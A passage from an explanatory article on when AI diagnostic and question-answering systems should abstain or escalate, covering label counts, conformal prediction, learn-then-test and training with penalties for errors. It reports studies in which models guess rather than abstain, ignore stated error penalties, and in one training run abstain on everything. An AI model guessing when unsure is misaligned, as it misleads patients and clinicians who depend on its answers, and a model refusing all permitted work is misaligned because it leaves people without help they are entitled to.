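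### Two hospitals with identical records

Han, Qu and colleagues proved a version of this objection in *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026). They consider a system that lists possible diagnoses and must include the right one for, say, 90% of the patients with each disease. The system has labelled cases from an old site and unlimited unlabelled records from a new one.

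Their proof compares two cases in which the records are identical but the true outcomes differ. For example, two hospitals, Eastside and Westside, might each have 1,000 chest-pain patients. At both, 900 patients have typical symptoms, and 100 of those 900 are having a heart attack. The other 100 patients have an unusual pattern of symptoms. None of them is having a heart attack at Eastside, but all of them are at Westside. The ages, heart tracings and blood tests are the same at both hospitals, so no analysis of the unlabelled records can tell the hospitals apart.

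Any rule based on those records must therefore treat the two hospitals alike. Westside has 200 heart attacks, so the rule must list "heart attack" for at least 180 of those patients. Even if it lists all 100 with typical symptoms, it must also list at least 80 of the 100 with the unusual pattern. At Eastside, the same rule gives at least 80 false warnings for patients with that pattern. More unlabelled records would not help, but diagnosing a few patients with the unusual pattern would show whether it indicates a heart attack at that hospital.

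A rule can avoid this problem by listing every diagnosis for every patient, just as a department can avoid wrong discharges by calling a doctor for everyone. The proof shows that a label-free rule cannot be both safe at Westside and as useful as possible at Eastside. Real hospitals rarely differ this much, but even a small difference can matter when the tolerance is 1%. If 100 patients with a stated risk of 0.5% actually have a risk of 5%, sending them home means missing about five heart attacks.

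Han and colleagues do not claim that label-free methods always fail. A guarantee is possible if some assumption links the new hospital to the labelled cases, and they give three examples:

- Covariate shift: the mix of patients changes, but patients with the same recorded findings have the same chance of each disease at both sites.
- Label shift: diseases become more or less common, but each disease produces the same findings as before.
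- A bounded density ratio: no combination of findings and diagnosis is more than, say, five times as common at the new site. If heart attacks with the unusual pattern made up 0.1% of the old cases, they could make up at most 0.5% of the new ones, which rules out Westside.

Any of these assumptions can be false without the records showing it. Suppose patients at the new hospital arrive sooner after their pain begins, and the records don't include when the pain began. The same low troponin level then carries a higher risk there, so the covariate shift assumption fails.

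*Certify or Refuse* (2026) assumes covariate shift and a limit on how much more common any type of patient can be. Its procedure either returns a threshold that meets both an error limit and a minimum coverage, or refuses. Because of the coverage requirement, escalating every case does not count as a success. A hospital that gets a refusal learns that its evidence is too weak, but a certified threshold is only as reliable as the assumptions behind it.

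### How the stakes set the number of labels

Suppose a hospital checks a random sample of *n* cases that its system answered and finds no errors. If the true error rate is *p*, the chance of such a result is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the error rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3 ÷ *n*.

The number of error-free cases required is about 3 divided by the tolerated error rate, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. A tolerance of 1% therefore requires about 300 error-free cases, and 0.1% requires about 3,000. If the true error rate is above the tolerance, the system has at most a 5% chance of passing.

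*SafeGround* (Wang, Fan and Wang, 2026) uses the exact form of this bound, which also covers samples that contain errors. The exact form gives the following sample sizes.

| Highest error rate allowed | Cases needed if none is wrong | If one is wrong | If two are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 46 | 61 |
| 5% | 59 | 93 | 124 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 | 628 |
| 0.1% | about 3,000 | about 4,740 | about 6,290 |

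A good system can easily fail a test with the minimum sample size. In the imaginary chest-pain department, 0.5% of the patients sent home have a heart attack, which is half the 1% limit. The chance of finding no heart attacks among 300 of those patients is only 22%. The department would have to check about 1,940 discharges and allow up to 12 errors to have an 80% chance of showing that the rate is below 1%.

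The department also has to decide which error rate it wants to limit. Checking 300 discharges gives an upper limit on the share of discharges that are wrong. To show that the system catches 99% of heart attacks, the department would need to check 299 patients with heart attacks and find that the system missed none of them. One patient in eight has a heart attack, so the department would have to diagnose about 2,400 patients to find that many.

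A random sample can include too few cases of rare diseases to set thresholds for them. Han and colleagues' method requires at least 74 labelled cases per category to set a useful threshold when there are 60 categories. This assumes a 90% target for each category and 95% confidence that all the targets are met. In a simulation with 345 categories, they drew an average of 91 labels per category at random, but when some categories were ten times as common as others, 59% of categories had too few labels for a threshold.

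A sample of discharges also measures only an average, which can hide a group at much higher risk. To find out whether the patients just above its threshold are safe, the department has to check about 300 of them.

### A pass mark that 137 questions could not settle

*AusClinBench* (Epstein, 2026) tested 28 AI models on Australian clinical rules, such as which medicines the state subsidises and when a patient needs urgent referral. Before running any model, Epstein decided that the best one would pass only if its whole 95% interval lay above a set mark, and fail only if the whole interval lay below it. If the interval crossed the mark, the benchmark would need more questions.

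OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra Pro did best, answering 127 of 137 scored questions correctly (92.7%). The confidence interval ran from 87.1% to 96.0%, which includes the 95% pass mark. At the same accuracy, it would take about 350 questions to show that the model falls short of that mark. Even a perfect score on 137 questions would leave an upper bound of about 2.2% on the error rate, so a test of this size cannot support a 1% tolerance.

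Labelling mistakes also matter more in a small sample. If two of the answers marked correct were wrong, the whole interval would fall below 95% and the verdict would change to a fail. Epstein, a general practitioner who wrote all the reference answers, had already corrected two of them. One, on rheumatic fever, came from a 2017 review, although the national guideline had changed in 2020. Epstein had marked nineteen models wrong for giving the current answer. Correcting this reference answer raised the estimated number of questions needed from about 205 to about 350.

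Epstein also raised the pass mark from 90% to 95% after seeing earlier results. The verdict is undecided at either mark, but moving a limit after seeing the data can undermine a guarantee, and so can repeated testing. Suppose a system is wrong in exactly 1% of its answers and a hospital keeps drawing new samples of 299 until one contains no errors. Each sample has a 5% chance of containing no errors, but the chance that at least one of ten samples contains none is 40%. The hospital should fix the sample size in advance or use a statistical bound that allows for repeated checks.

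### Conformal prediction

Labelled cases can also set the threshold. Conformal prediction uses them to decide how long a list of possible diagnoses must be. Suppose a hospital has 99 labelled patients and wants the list to include the right diagnosis 90% of the time. It scores how badly the model did on each patient, using a measure such as one minus the probability the model assigned to the true diagnosis. It then takes the 90th lowest score as the cut-off. For a new patient, the system lists every diagnosis whose score is no higher than the cut-off.

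If the new patient comes from the same population, the score of that patient's true diagnosis is equally likely to take any of the 100 places among the sorted scores, so it has a 90% chance of falling at or below the cut-off. This holds even if the model's probabilities are badly calibrated, though a poor model will produce long lists. A finite cut-off needs at least nine labelled cases for a 90% target and 99 for a 99% target.

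The guarantee is an average over all patients, so good results on common diseases can hide failures on rare ones. Han and colleagues set a cut-off on clip-art pictures of 65 kinds of object and applied it to photographs. The lists included the right object 98.1% of the time on average, but only 19.2% of the time for the worst category. Setting a separate cut-off for each category raised the worst figure to 86.4%. In an action-recognition test that switched from one type of sensor to another, separate cut-offs made almost no difference, and the lists included the right action only about half the time.

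An average over all patients is also a poor guide to results for those on whom a system acts alone. Zitnik Lab's *Act or Defer* describes StratCP, a method that sets a separate error limit for those patients. For each possible action, StratCP compares the patient's score with those of labelled cases and selects patients so that, on average, no more than 5% of the chosen actions are wrong. For each remaining patient, it gives a doctor a list of possible diagnoses to consider. These patients tend to be harder to diagnose, so StratCP sets the length of their lists using only labelled cases that it would also have passed to a doctor.

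In a test on 39 eye conditions, StratCP acted on an average of 119.2 patients and was wrong for 4.8% of them. Standard conformal prediction acted on 97.5 and was wrong for 4.0%. When the task was to find brain tumours with a mutation in the IDH gene, which helps determine the type of tumour, 4.6% of StratCP's positive calls were wrong, compared with 9.6% for standard conformal prediction, which was above the 5% limit.

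StratCP also selected brain-tumour patients predicted to survive at least 18 months. Of these, 95.4% did, compared with 77.7% of those selected by a simple threshold on the model's top prediction. StratCP needs labelled cases from the setting where the hospital will use it. A 5% error budget would be far too loose for deciding which people with chest pain to send home. The budget also holds only on average, so a hospital with an unlucky set of labelled cases could exceed it.

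### Learn-then-test

Learn-then-test limits the chance of such an unlucky result. Developers first fix a list of possible thresholds, then run the system on labelled cases not used for anything else. For each threshold, they count the answered cases and the errors, and calculate how likely so few errors would be if the true error rate were exactly at the limit. The threshold passes if that probability is low enough. Developers can then choose the passing threshold with the highest coverage. If none passes, they have no certified threshold.

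When developers test more thresholds, the chance that an unsafe one passes by luck increases, so each has to meet a stricter standard. For a single threshold, 299 error-free cases are enough to show with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 1%. If developers test 100 thresholds and divide the 5% chance of wrongly accepting one equally among them, each threshold needs 757 error-free cases. Developers can avoid much of this extra labelling by using other data to narrow the list first.

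Khanmohammadi, Thind and Ghassemi (2026), in *Adapt or Calibrate?*, measured how much a hospital could automate in this way. They used five open-weight models, which a hospital can run on its own computers, to answer questions about medical images. On one collection, SLAKE, with 1,047 labelled questions and a 20% error limit, the models could answer at most 11.5% of questions when all five shared a threshold. With separate thresholds, the three most accurate models could each answer about half. No shared threshold met a 10% limit on any collection. The models were right on only 31% to 72% of the questions, so stronger models would probably do better.

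Two simpler methods often exceeded the 20% error limit. A fixed threshold of 80%, which needs no labels, exceeded it in 12 of the 28 combinations of model, dataset and confidence score in which it accepted any answers. Choosing the loosest threshold that met the limit on the labelled cases, with no allowance for chance, exceeded it in 14 of 36 combinations. Learn-then-test exceeded it in 1 of 20 combinations.

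A hospital can also use some of its labels to improve the confidence score. With 1,000 SLAKE labels, Khanmohammadi and colleagues used half to retrain a score and half to set the threshold. This raised the share of questions that the five models could answer together from 6.8% to 37.6%. With only 500 labels, the same split could reduce this share. One model with a good score could answer 48.7% of the questions when all the labels were used to set the threshold, but only 5.1% after the split.

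These calculations assume that the cases are independent. All five models answered each SLAKE question, and they tended to succeed or fail together. For one confidence score, counting every answer separately appeared to certify 26.9% of the answers, compared with 6.0% when each question counted once. The looser threshold broke the 20% limit when applied to new questions. For the same reason, a hospital should not count ten visits by one patient as ten independent cases in its sample.

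### Testing a rule that can stop, continue or escalate

CROS, the method in *Safe to Stop?*, applies learn-then-test to a whole diagnostic process. After each test result, a separate model, trained on cases with known diagnoses, estimates the risk that the current diagnosis is wrong. CROS accepts the diagnosis if this risk is low enough and otherwise continues with the next test. If the risk is still too high after a set number of tests, it refers the patient to a person.

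CROS used data from 1,834 emergency patients with abdominal pain, whose diagnoses fell into nine categories. The goal was a selective error of at most 25% and coverage of at least 70%. CROS used 1,100 of the patients for training and design, 367 for the statistical tests and 367 for a final evaluation.

CROS diagnosed 280 of the 367 patients and got 51 of those diagnoses (18.2%) wrong. If its true error rate were 25%, it would make about 70 errors on average, and the chance of 51 or fewer would be 0.43%. If its true coverage were 70%, it would diagnose about 257 patients on average, and the chance of 280 or more would be 0.44%. Both chances are well below 5%, so CROS met both goals on these patients.

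In the final evaluation, CROS had an average selective error of 16.9% at 78.8% coverage, compared with 30.8% for the original system, which answered every case. It also ordered fewer tests, 0.68 per patient instead of 1.53. Part of the improvement came from escalating hard cases. When the original system escalated patients below a confidence threshold, its selective error fell to 23.2% at 77.4% coverage. CROS's risk estimates probably explain much of the remaining difference. They ranked wrong diagnoses above right ones with an AUC of 0.853, compared with 0.715 for the model's highest stated probability.

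These results are not a guarantee, because the developers had already seen the labels while working on earlier versions. The results also depended on how the developers divided the patients used for training and design. When they redivided these patients 20 times and designed the system again each time, CROS, which randomly assigns each patient to one of three stopping rules, met the goals in only six attempts. A simpler version with a single stopping rule met them in 15. *Safe to Stop?* therefore recommends fixing every detail in advance and testing once on new patients. If no rule passes, the developers should not use the one that came closest.

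The underlying model's error rate was 28.3% from the patient's initial history and measurements, 27.5% after one test and 34.3% after all 12, so ordering every available test does not necessarily make a system's answer safer. This does not show that testing harms diagnosis in general, because roughly 60% to 80% of the tests the model requested at each step had no recorded result.

The overall error rate also hid large differences between diseases. CROS was wrong on three of the 85 appendicitis patients it diagnosed, but on nine of 18 with diverticulitis, an inflammation of the bowel. It misdiagnosed all ten patients whose pain had no specific cause. A 25% limit is much too loose for most decisions made without a doctor. With a 1% limit, 280 patients would have been too few even if CROS had made no errors, because 299 are needed.

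### Choosing between systems with few labels

A hospital may also want labels to choose between two systems. This can take fewer labels than measuring either system's error rate, because only cases that exactly one system gets right affect the comparison. But the choice can still be hard if the systems are similarly accurate.

*When Should We Intervene at Test Time?* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of adapting an image classifier to damaged pictures. With 75 labels, the chance of choosing the worse option was 24% to 39% for pictures with altered brightness or heavy compression. With 300 labels, it fell to between 2% and 16%. For pictures with random noise, the chance was 2% to 14% with only 75 labels. These were everyday pictures, so the figures do not carry over to medicine, but they show that a few dozen labels may not be enough to pick the better system.

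More labels help only if the sample is unbiased. Suppose a hospital is comparing two systems, and the first is two percentage points more accurate. If the way the hospital selects cases lowers the first system's measured accuracy by three points and leaves the second's unchanged, the first will appear one point less accurate. A larger sample will then only make the hospital more confident in the wrong choice.

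### Silent running and random audits

A hospital can run the system silently to collect a fair sample without putting patients at risk. The system processes each patient on arrival, but the staff do not see its output and treat everyone as usual. The hospital later compares the system's decisions with the final diagnoses. If the system would send home 60% of patients, a silent run on 500 patients gives about 300 discharge decisions to check, which is enough to support a 1% limit on wrong discharges if none is wrong. A 0.1% limit would take at least 5,000 patients. Silent running also prevents the system's advice from changing the outcomes used to test it.

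Once the system is live, the hospital should keep checking a random sample of the cases it answers. Checking only escalated cases is easier, because a doctor has already seen them, but it misses the errors that matter most. In the imaginary department, all the wrong discharges are among the 600 patients sent home. If the system began sending home ten more patients with heart attacks, doctors would see ten fewer among the escalated cases and could mistake the drop for a quiet month.

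Statistical corrections cannot fully solve this problem. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026) derives a way to estimate a model's errors on a new population when only selected cases have labels. The method relies on four assumptions, two of which can't be tested directly with the available data. If a hospital never checks anyone above the threshold, it has no diagnoses from similar patients to use in estimating the missing ones.

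An audit can sample some patients at a higher rate than others. Suppose 200 of the 600 patients sent home have a stated risk between 0.5% and 1%, and the other 400 have a lower one. The department could check half of the first group and a tenth of the second, or 140 patients in all. Each missed heart attack found would then count as two in the first group and as ten in the second. These weights keep the estimate unbiased, but the result could depend heavily on a single miss in the second group, so the simple 3/*n* bound no longer applies.

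Following up the selected patients may be harder than choosing them. Someone has to telephone the patients who went home, or check other hospitals' records, to find out whether they were treated elsewhere. If the hospital cannot trace ten patients in a sample of 300, and all ten could have had heart attacks, it cannot show that the error rate is below 1% without assuming something about them. Patients who are hard to trace may also be more likely to have become seriously ill.

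Labels go out of date as well. Zhang and colleagues simulated a sudden change in the correct labels while the predictions and the mix of cases stayed the same, so monitoring unlabelled cases would not have revealed the change. A program that relied on all its past labels stopped asking for new ones, and its accuracy fell from 72.2% to 22.5%. When the program gave old labels less weight, its accuracy recovered to 67.7%.

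Later checks are therefore still needed even if doctors review a system's first cases, as in Utah. Even a small continuing audit can catch a large change fairly quickly. If selective error rises from 0.5% to 3%, a random check of 100 discharges has about a 95% chance of finding at least one error. Finding one would give the department reason to check more cases or raise the threshold while it investigates. It would not prove that the rate had risen, since the same check would find at least one error about 39% of the time even at 0.5%.

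## Telling or training a language model to weigh the stakes

Language models follow written instructions, so a hospital could tell one how serious an error would be and let it decide when to abstain. The hospital would have to decide that seriousness itself, but it would need no labelled cases. This approach works only if the model can estimate its own chance of being right and acts on that estimate. Developers can also try to train this behaviour by penalising wrong answers.

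### A threshold in the prompt

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that models guess because tests reward guessing. Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess never scores worse than admitting ignorance. Of the ten popular benchmarks the paper examines, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and one gave partial credit.

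OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) illustrates the problem using results from SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The model o4-mini got 24% right and 75% wrong, and abstained on 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong, and abstained on 52%. Ranking by accuracy puts o4-mini first, although it made almost three times as many errors.

Kalai and colleagues propose writing a threshold *t* into the instructions and deducting enough points for errors that answering pays only above *t*. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer loses *k*. A model with confidence *p* can then expect

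*p* − (1 − *p*) × *k*

points from answering, which is more than zero when *p* > *k* ÷ (1 + *k*). Setting the right side equal to *t* gives

penalty *k* = *t* ÷ (1 − *t*).

Applying these penalties to the SimpleQA results gives the following scores.

| Threshold | Penalty for a wrong answer | o4-mini, points per 100 questions | gpt-5-thinking-mini, points per 100 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | −51 | −4 |
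| 90% | 9 | −651 | −212 |
| 99% | 99 | −7,401 | −2,552 |

A model that never answered would score zero, and both models score below that at all three thresholds. A model that took the penalty into account should have answered fewer questions.

This is Chow's rule in the form of an exam marking scheme. At a threshold of 99%, a wrong answer is 100 points worse than a right one and an abstention is 1 point worse, the same ratio of 100 to 1 as in the chest-pain department. (For a 75% threshold, the paper prints a penalty of 2, but its formula gives 3.)

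Kalai and colleagues agree that an ideal penalty would reflect real harm, but consider this impractical for a general benchmark because the harm depends on the use. They would accept somewhat arbitrary thresholds, as long as the instructions state them. One model could then be the best at every threshold, whereas without a stated threshold, the penalty determines whether a bold or a cautious model scores higher. A hospital is in a better position than a benchmark designer because it knows how the model will be used and can set *t* to match its own stakes.

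A later version of the argument, published in *Nature* in 2026, gives *t* points for abstaining, 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, which leads to the same threshold. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) summarises the accompanying test, in which four frontier models abstained more as *t* rose. At thresholds of 75% and 90%, however, all four scored less than they would have by never answering, so fewer than 75% of their answers were right at the first threshold and fewer than 90% at the second.

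### Models that answered whatever the penalty

Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, found that models responded even less to the stakes. They gave 11 frontier models school maths problems, graduate-level science questions and medical exam questions from the MedQA collection. The prompt allowed the models to abstain without losing points and set the penalty for a wrong answer at 1, 5, 25 or 100 points, which corresponds to confidence thresholds of 50%, 83%, 96% and 99%.

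The models typically abstained on fewer than 1% of the questions and got more than 10% wrong, and neither rate changed much as the penalty rose. A model that answers all 100 questions and gets 10 wrong scores 80 points when the penalty for each wrong answer is 1, but −910 when it is 100. Models trained to reason at length, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-Reasoner, did no better than the rest. Mohamadi and colleagues attribute this behaviour to the usual training, which rewards a wrong answer at least as much as an abstention.

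The fault could lie in the models' confidence or in how they use it. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) examined both with RiskEval, a test that asks models for their confidence as well as their answers. Neither the stated confidence nor the abstention rate changed much as the penalty for wrong answers rose from 0.1 to 100. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, when the penalty was 10 or more, nine of ten models made the choice their stated confidence called for on fewer than half of the questions. Explicitly telling the models to use that confidence when deciding made almost no difference.

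A simple program that compared the stated confidence with the threshold made better decisions than all ten models. On a scale adjusted for the size of the penalty, it raised GPT-5-nano's score from −0.69 to almost zero and Gemini 3 Flash's from −0.52 to −0.17. The program used no labels, but every model still scored below zero, so never answering would have been better. Wang and colleagues conclude that models often have useful information about their uncertainty but don't act on it. On this exam, though, the stated confidence was also badly calibrated, with an average error of 47 to 85 percentage points, depending on the model.

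Prompts did affect models' behaviour in some experiments. Moon cites one by Kumaran and colleagues in which large models abstained more as the stated threshold rose, although GPT-4o still declined 47% of the questions at a threshold of 10%. In another, by Wu and colleagues, models made better choices when the researchers split the task into answering, estimating confidence and working out the expected score. A hospital could use that kind of prompt, but the model's choices would still depend on its confidence estimate.

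### Newer models guess less

The models in these tests date from 2025 or earlier, and some newer ones abstain far more often. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, runs a benchmark of factual knowledge called AA-Omniscience, with questions on health, law, business and other fields. One of its measures is the share of wrong answers among all the questions a model fails to answer correctly:

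guessing rate = wrong answers ÷ (wrong answers + partial answers + abstentions).

In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported a guessing rate of 51% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at its maximum effort setting, down from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, which uses a revised set of questions introduced in October, shows the lowest rates for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon, at 4% each.

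LFM3-1.7B, a far smaller model, has the next lowest guessing rate, 8%, so a low rate doesn't show that a model has wide knowledge. It may even be easier for a small model to identify questions it can't answer. In OpenAI's example, a model with no Māori can decline a question in that language, while a model with a little Māori has to estimate whether it has enough to answer.

The guessing rate also differs from selective error. Claude Fable 5.2, at its maximum setting, answered 79% of the questions correctly and had the highest net score, 67. The net score subtracts wrong answers from right ones, so the model must have answered about 12% of the questions wrongly, which makes its guessing rate about 57%. Yet only about 13% of the answers it gave were wrong. The net score uses a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer. With the penalty of 9 that goes with a 90% threshold, the same answers would lose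 29 points per 100 questions.

Kalai and colleagues wanted the main leaderboards to change, since a few extra tests of guessing would have little influence. Artificial Analysis has moved in that direction. Its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* now gives the guessing rate a 5% weight in the firm's main index, and accuracy on the same questions 10%. This gives developers a reason to train models to abstain, but a single guessing rate does not measure whether a model would abstain more if a hospital raised the threshold from 90% to 99%.

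### Abstaining without following the threshold

Moon's study separates those two things. For a stated threshold to work, Moon argues, three conditions must hold:

- Abstaining must be a reply the model can give.
- The model must compare the threshold with a probability of being right.
- It must have a usable estimate of that probability, and use it.

A model can meet the first condition and fail the other two, and its abstention rate alone would not show this.

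The main experiment used four small open models, each at three stages of its training, for 12 versions in total. Moon gave each version 500 factual questions and told it to abstain if its probability of being correct was below *t*. Some prompts had an extra line telling the model to reply with only its answer or "I abstain". The average abstention rates were as follows.

| | No threshold stated | 50% | 75% | 90% |
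|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the extra line | 4% | 24% | 20% | 19% |
| With the extra line | 54% | 93% | 91% | 92% |

At a threshold of 75%, the extra line raised abstention from 20% to 91%. Raising the threshold from 50% to 90% reduced abstention slightly, by 0.8 percentage points with the line and 5.5 points without it, when it should have increased it. Testing these models at only one threshold, with the line in the prompt, would have made them look very cautious.

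Abstention had little room to rise from 93%. But in four other models, which abstained on 38% to 66% of the questions with the extra line, the higher threshold added at most 3.4 percentage points. Changing the wording had a much larger effect. Without the extra line, three other ways of stating the same 75% threshold produced abstention rates of 10%, 24% and 35%, and asking for a short reply lowered the rate to 9%.

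Moon also checked whether each version's decisions were consistent. A model with a fixed estimate of its chance of being right cannot decline a question at a threshold of 75% and then answer it at 90%. Without the extra line, the 12 versions reversed themselves in this way on an average of 13.5% of the questions, and the worst did so on 40%. Some of these reversals may have happened because the stated threshold changed the model's estimate.

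A hospital can run this check on its own unlabelled records by giving the model each case at several thresholds and counting the reversals. Many reversals would be a good reason not to rely on the prompt, but few reversals would be only weak evidence that it works, because a model that always abstains never reverses. With the extra line, Moon's models reversed on at most 7.6% of the questions, but the threshold had almost no effect on the models.

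Moon tested the second condition directly by supplying the probability. The prompt showed a model its own answer, stated the chance that the answer was correct, and gave a threshold. If the stated chance was 80%, for example, the model should give the answer when the threshold was 50% and abstain when it was 90%. The 12 versions averaged 0.037 on a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following the rule exactly. They averaged 0.18 when the prompt described the choice without an actual question.

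Two larger models, Qwen3-14B (0.46) and Phi-4 (0.31), did better, but raising the threshold from 50% to 90% increased their abstention on real questions by only about three points. Evidently, a model that can apply a threshold to a given probability won't necessarily apply it to its own answers. All the models in the study had 32 billion parameters or fewer, so frontier models may respond better, as the four in the *Nature* test did.

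Moon's evidence on the third condition is less clear. On average, the models withheld more correct answers than they would have if they had abstained on the answers they rated least likely to be right, but the size and direction of this difference varied between versions.

### Putting the threshold outside the model

The alternative is to let the model answer and have a program decide whether to release the answer. In Moon's version, the model answers every question, even if unsure. In a new conversation, it then judges whether that answer is true, and the program records the probability it gives to "true". The program corrects this probability using labelled questions and releases the answer only if the result is above *t*. Raising *t* can therefore never increase coverage, however the model interprets the word "threshold".

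| Threshold | Coverage with the prompt and extra line | Accuracy of those answers | Coverage with the outside threshold | Accuracy of those answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 7% | 82% | 46% | 71% |
| 75% | 9% | 84% | 17% | 82% |
| 90% | 8% | 81% | 4% | 89% |

At 50%, the outside threshold let through over six times as many answers as the other method and scored clearly better. At 75%, the two methods' scores were too close to tell apart, and at 90% the advantage was small because the program released so few answers.

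The correction step needs labels. In a test on the final version of OLMo 3 7B at a 75% threshold, using the uncorrected probability scored −0.89 points per question, far worse than never answering. The score rose to −0.04 with 100 labelled questions, +0.02 with 200, and +0.04 with all 2,540. A few hundred labels were therefore enough to do slightly better than never answering, but chest pain requires a threshold far higher than 75%.

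The labels also had to come from similar questions. When Moon used labels from one trivia collection to correct the probabilities on another with more obscure subjects, the program released 29% of the answers at the 75% threshold and scored below zero. When the labels came from the more obscure collection instead, the program was too cautious on the other one but still useful. A hospital that puts the threshold outside the model therefore needs labels to control errors, though not to control coverage.

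### Penalising errors during training

Mohamadi and colleagues tried to change the model itself with Reinforced Hesitation, a form of reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many problems, and training strengthens the behaviour that earned a high reward. The usual reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. Reinforced Hesitation gives +1 for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −λ for a wrong answer, where λ is the penalty. As in the marking scheme above, answering has a higher expected reward than saying "I don't know" only when the chance of being right exceeds λ ÷ (1 + λ).

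They first trained a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, on puzzles about islanders who always lie or always tell the truth. With no penalty, it almost never abstained and got about 15% of the puzzles wrong. With a penalty of 1, 2 or 5, it got fewer than 2% wrong. It then abstained on 5% to 10% of the easy puzzles but 60% to 95% of the hard ones, so it had learned something about which puzzles it was likely to get wrong.

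With a penalty of 10, the model abstained on 97% of the easy puzzles after 80 training steps. By step 300 this had fallen to 10%, while it still declined over 95% of the hard ones. With a penalty of 20, it ended up abstaining on everything, probably because a model that always abstains always gets a reward of zero, so it never gets a training signal that answering some puzzles would increase its reward. A penalty of 20 corresponds to a threshold of only 95%, and the 99% threshold in the chest-pain department would need a penalty of 99.

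The results were less clear on harder problems from MATH, a collection of competition mathematics. Mohamadi and colleagues trained separate copies of Qwen3.5-4B with different penalties and tested them on 2,538 problems. The last three columns show the resulting scores under three penalties, in points per 100 problems.

| Penalty in training | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Score at a penalty of 1 | Score at a penalty of 10 | Score at a penalty of 99 |
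|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.6% | 11.4% | almost none | 77 | −25 | −1,040 |
| 1 | 87.6% | 6.25% | about 6% | 81 | 25 | −531 |
| 10 | about 63% | 2.75% | 34.4% | 60 | 35 | −209 |

A penalty of 1 removed almost half of the errors and lost only one correct answer in 100. Raising the penalty from 0 to 10 removed about nine errors per 100 problems but also about 26 correct answers, which is worthwhile only if an error loses more than about three times what a correct answer earns. The most cautious copy still got 4.2% of its answers wrong, so at a 99% threshold it would do better to give no answers.

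Mohamadi and colleagues also compared their method, Reinforced Hesitation, with a model trained to state its confidence, using a threshold on that confidence to choose which of the model's answers to keep. Reinforced Hesitation scored higher whenever errors carried a penalty, especially a large one. This is the main argument for training the model to make the decision itself, despite the control that an outside threshold gives.

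The training needs problems with known answers. Mathematics has plenty because a program can check the answers, and medicine has exam questions. Models trained on one collection of medical exam questions showed the same trade-off between errors and abstentions, and it carried over to MedQA, which they had not seen in training. A hospital could therefore use such a model without labelling its own patients' cases, but it would be assuming that those cases are as predictable as exam questions.

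### Passing abstentions on

When a model abstains, the problem can go to another model before it reaches a person. Mohamadi and colleagues put each MATH problem to the most cautious copy first, then to progressively bolder ones, and kept the first answer they got. If they left out the copy trained without a penalty, this chain got 88.5% right and 6.9% wrong, and abstained on 4.6%, using about 1.5 attempts per problem. It was right as often as the unpenalised copy alone and wrong much less often. Adding that copy at the end raised correct answers to 90.0% and wrong ones to 10.0%.

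The most cautious copy alone got 2.75% wrong, and even the shorter chain made about two and a half times as many errors. Asking a single model again after it abstains has a similar effect. On the logic puzzles, the copy trained with a penalty of 1 abstained on 19.5% at the first attempt. When the researchers let it retry each abstention until it answered, up to 64 attempts in all, it got 92.5% right instead of 77.5%, but wrong answers rose from 3% to 7%. If errors are serious, a question should go to a doctor the first time the model abstains.

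### Training one model for every penalty

A hospital would find it awkward to use a separate model for each penalty, since a missed heart attack and a missed sprain need different thresholds. Mohamadi and colleagues therefore trained one copy on MATH with a penalty that varied at random between 0 and 10 and appeared in the prompt. This copy abstained more when the stated penalty was higher, but its abstention rate differed by only 8 percentage points between the lowest and highest penalties, compared with 34 for the separately trained copies. A copy trained only on the average penalty, 3.6, did slightly better. The researchers suggest that the changes in penalty acted partly as noise during training.

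Moon had mixed results with a different kind of training, which gave OLMo 3 examples of when to answer and when to abstain at thresholds of 50% and 90%. The trained model answered 31% of the questions at the 50% threshold but only 17% at 30%, a looser threshold that was not in its training. After training on four thresholds, it answered more questions at looser thresholds (64% at 30%, 27% at 50% and 5% at 75%), and reversals almost disappeared. At 75%, however, it still did no better than never answering. The two-threshold training worked better on another model, Qwen2.5-7B, which scored above zero at 75% without training on that threshold.

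The learned caution was also easy to undo. When Moon added the sentence "Keep your reply to a few words" to the prompt, OLMo 3 answered about 93% of the questions at the 75% threshold, whether it had trained on two thresholds or four. A hospital could make the same change to get shorter replies, so it would need to recheck after every prompt edit how often the model abstains.

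## Fixed error limits and mandatory human review

A regulator or hospital can also set limits that apply regardless of any cost calculation, such as a maximum error rate or a list of the kinds of case that a person must always decide.

Part of the argument for such limits is moral. If one missed heart attack counts as much as 100 further checks, a department should accept one missed heart attack to spare 101 people a few hours' wait. Some people reject that exchange because the patient who dies gains nothing from the time the others save. Their objection can justify a limit that the department may not loosen for convenience, though not a limit of zero, because sending anyone home carries some risk.

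People can also choose how heavily to weight each kind of error to justify the result they want. In the imaginary chest-pain department, lowering the ratio from 100 to 50 raises the tolerance from 1% to 2% and sends home about 50 more of every 1,000 patients. A department short of beds has a reason to prefer the lower ratio, and no outsider can prove that ratio wrong. A 1% cap also implies a ratio of 100 to 1, but someone not responsible for the beds can set the cap in advance. An inspector can then check a sample of discharges against the cap without debating how much weight a missed heart attack deserves.

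### Acceptable miss rates for chest pain

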